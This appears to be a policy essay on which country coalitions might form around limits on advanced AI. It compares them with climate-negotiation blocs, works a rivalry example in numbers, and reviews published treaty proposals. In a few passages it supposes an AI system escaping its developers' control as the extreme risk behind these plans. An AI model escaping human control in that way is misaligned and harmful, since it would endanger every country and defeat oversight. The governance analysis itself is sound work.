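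France and Britain were also missing from the original list, and both have more at stake as developers. They took part in a separate initiative in Paris on 9 November, where governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, supported independent assessments and ways to interrupt models. The French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. The Paris text was easier to sign because it left more to each government and company.

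This group's obvious counterparts are the small islands and the High Ambition Coalition. Like them, it has moral arguments and many members but controls little of the activity it wants to limit. The strongest objection is that its members could stop supporting a rule once it burdened them. The islands' exemption spared them that burden, whereas AI adopters would have to give up systems they use.

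### Late developers defending room to catch up

A fourth coalition could argue that countries behind in AI should not have to stop where they are. China, India, Brazil, the Gulf states and parts of Europe might join it. They could ask for higher thresholds, a transition period or guaranteed access to the best models. BASIC made a similar argument in climate talks when it defended room for growth and opposed binding limits on developing countries.

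Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called AI a "shared asset of humanity" and objected to exclusive groups (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Europe shares China's interest in not being left behind. At a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December, Hungary called for an international agreement on AI safety, while Germany's digital minister said Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers (UA.News, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). Germany's chancellor had signed the call for control in September, so one government can support both control and catching up until someone proposes an actual limit.

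Exempting poor countries is harder to justify for dangerous AI than for carbon. The extra warming is usually small when a poor country emits more to build schools and power stations, but if it trains an AI system that its developers cannot control, the damage might not depend on how far behind the country was. Late-developing countries also have conflicting loyalties. India, for example, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which helps keep technology from China.

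### Where the comparison with climate fails

No country is as distinctly exposed to extreme AI risk as atoll nations like Tuvalu are to sea-level rise. A system that escaped human control could harm any country with computers, including the one that built it. In the climate theory, differences in exposure separate countries. If exposure to extreme AI risk is much the same everywhere, costs and beliefs about the risk should determine the coalitions instead. Ordinary harms such as job losses and cyberattacks are less evenly spread, so they may divide countries more than the extreme risks do.

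If one of ten equal emitters refuses to cut, the other nine still deliver nine-tenths of the planned reduction. But if one of ten AI developers refuses to stop and loses control of its system, the other nine may achieve very little by stopping. Winning over a single holdout therefore matters much more with AI, and the holdout can demand more in return for joining.

Rivals may also care about gaining more than each other. Suppose that a limit would benefit the United States by 10 and China by 20. If each government counts only its own gain, both accept. If each also subtracts 0.6 times the other's gain, the United States values the agreement at 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2 and refuses it, while China values it at 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 14.

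A transfer of 2 from China to the United States would fix this, because the American value would rise to 12 − 0.6 × 18, or 1.2, while China's would still be positive at 10.8. The two values add up to (1 − w) times the total gain of 30, so their sum shrinks as rivalry grows. At w = 1 the sum is zero, and no side payment can make both values positive. Governments that feared a common catastrophe would presumably put less weight on the rival's gain, so a convincing warning could help both by raising the benefits of a limit and by reducing the rivalry over how to share them.

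In other respects, AI should be easier to limit than fossil fuel emissions. Almost every country burns fossil fuels, but only a few states control the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. An agreement among perhaps six governments could cover most of the inputs, though it would become less effective if developers learned to train powerful models with fewer or older chips.

AI also has no equivalent of the COP and its consensus rule. Sympathetic governments can therefore make rules without waiting for opponents. But small states lose the formal equality that made AOSIS useful, and each power can take its proposals to the forum where it has the most support. Stubb prefers something like the IAEA, while the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told Politico he would welcome action by the G7 and G20. Without a single forum in which every government has to negotiate, durable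 blocs like those in the climate talks may not form.

### Published proposals for AI treaty coalitions

The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears artificial superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems. The two would be the first members of its executive council, and each could verify compliance independently. Other powerful states might join them later. MIRI's *Summary* adds that members could impose sanctions on outsiders. If other methods failed, members could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

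The draft agreement correctly starts with the two states whose participation matters most. But it offers little to a middle power that dislikes taking orders from them, and threatening force against a nuclear-armed state would be either reckless or hard to believe. Members would also worry about competing with companies outside the agreement, so early reluctance could spread.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to a defensive alliance rather than a non-proliferation treaty. Rivals have often joined forces against an urgent common threat. Britain and the Soviet Union, for example, became allies within weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. But everyone could see the German armies, while governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is a threat, a prize or both. The analogy suggests how governments might act once they agreed on the danger, but it doesn't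 explain how they would reach that agreement.

Other proposals would begin with middle powers. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr want India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before deployment and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They hope for common red lines by the Geneva AI summit in June 2027, and cite more than 30 leaders' support for the September call. Market access gives these countries leverage because, unlike moral pressure, it costs companies money if they refuse. But it works only if the members all enforce the conditions, and they would lose access to useful systems if a developer refused.

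Some campaigners go further and want middle powers to jointly deter anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. They argue that a superpower that built it could dominate middle powers if it kept control of the technology, and could kill them if it didn't. One objection is that the United States could press members one at a time with tariffs or security threats, and the first to leave would get the best terms. Heavy penalties for leaving might keep members in, but they would also discourage countries from joining.

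In a rival plan, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects American companies to develop superintelligence and advises democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States while it still needs them to beat China. Countries that followed this advice would have an interest in American success and little reason to demand a halt. As with the bargain over shared power, they could lose their leverage as soon as the United States had won.

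Brookings is sceptical about matching the superpowers' spending, which no coalition of middle powers could do. It recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses of AI, where control and reliability matter more than cost. That would make them less dependent on foreign systems without requiring anyone to accept a limit.

Amodei would start with American law. In his September essay, he argued for democratic governments and companies to jointly regulate the pace of AI, and for coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. Domestic rules could make an international limit easier to accept. The EU, for example, lost little by accepting a new Kyoto target in Durban because its own law already required the cut. China would still have reason to object to a slower pace while the other side restricts its access to chips.

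Any of these plans may have to wait for a crisis, since Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid global progress may become politically possible only then. A crisis would raise perceived exposure in many countries at once, but governments that blamed each other for it might become less willing to cooperate.

### Signs that would favour one forecast over another

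General statements about human control are weak evidence of a government's position, because nearly any government can sign them. The best evidence would be a government accepting a burden, such as lost sales, a smaller data centre or an inspection of its own laboratories.

| Sign | Forecast it would favour |
|---|---|
| Washington and Beijing agree on a shared test that can delay a release | A pact between the two |
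| Their dialogue produces only incident alerts after several rounds | A joint refusal |
| Both restrict other countries' access to powerful models but not their own training | A pact at other countries' expense |
| Chip suppliers jointly ask for guaranteed orders or security promises | A supplier coalition |
| Signatories of the September call make market access conditional on the same tests, with a start date | A coalition of exposed countries |
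| China, India or Gulf states propose higher thresholds for countries that are behind | A coalition of late developers |

Some of these signs could appear soon. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A pact becomes more plausible if American negotiators offer easier access to chips in return for safety commitments. Britain plans to make AI prominent in its 2027 G20 presidency. The UN General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, ahead of the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

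Six American companies have signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration, agreeing to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). If an auditor's warning delays a profitable model, the United States will have less to lose from an international rule that requires the same. If the companies miss the deadlines without consequences, other governments will have good reason to doubt an American promise to stop.
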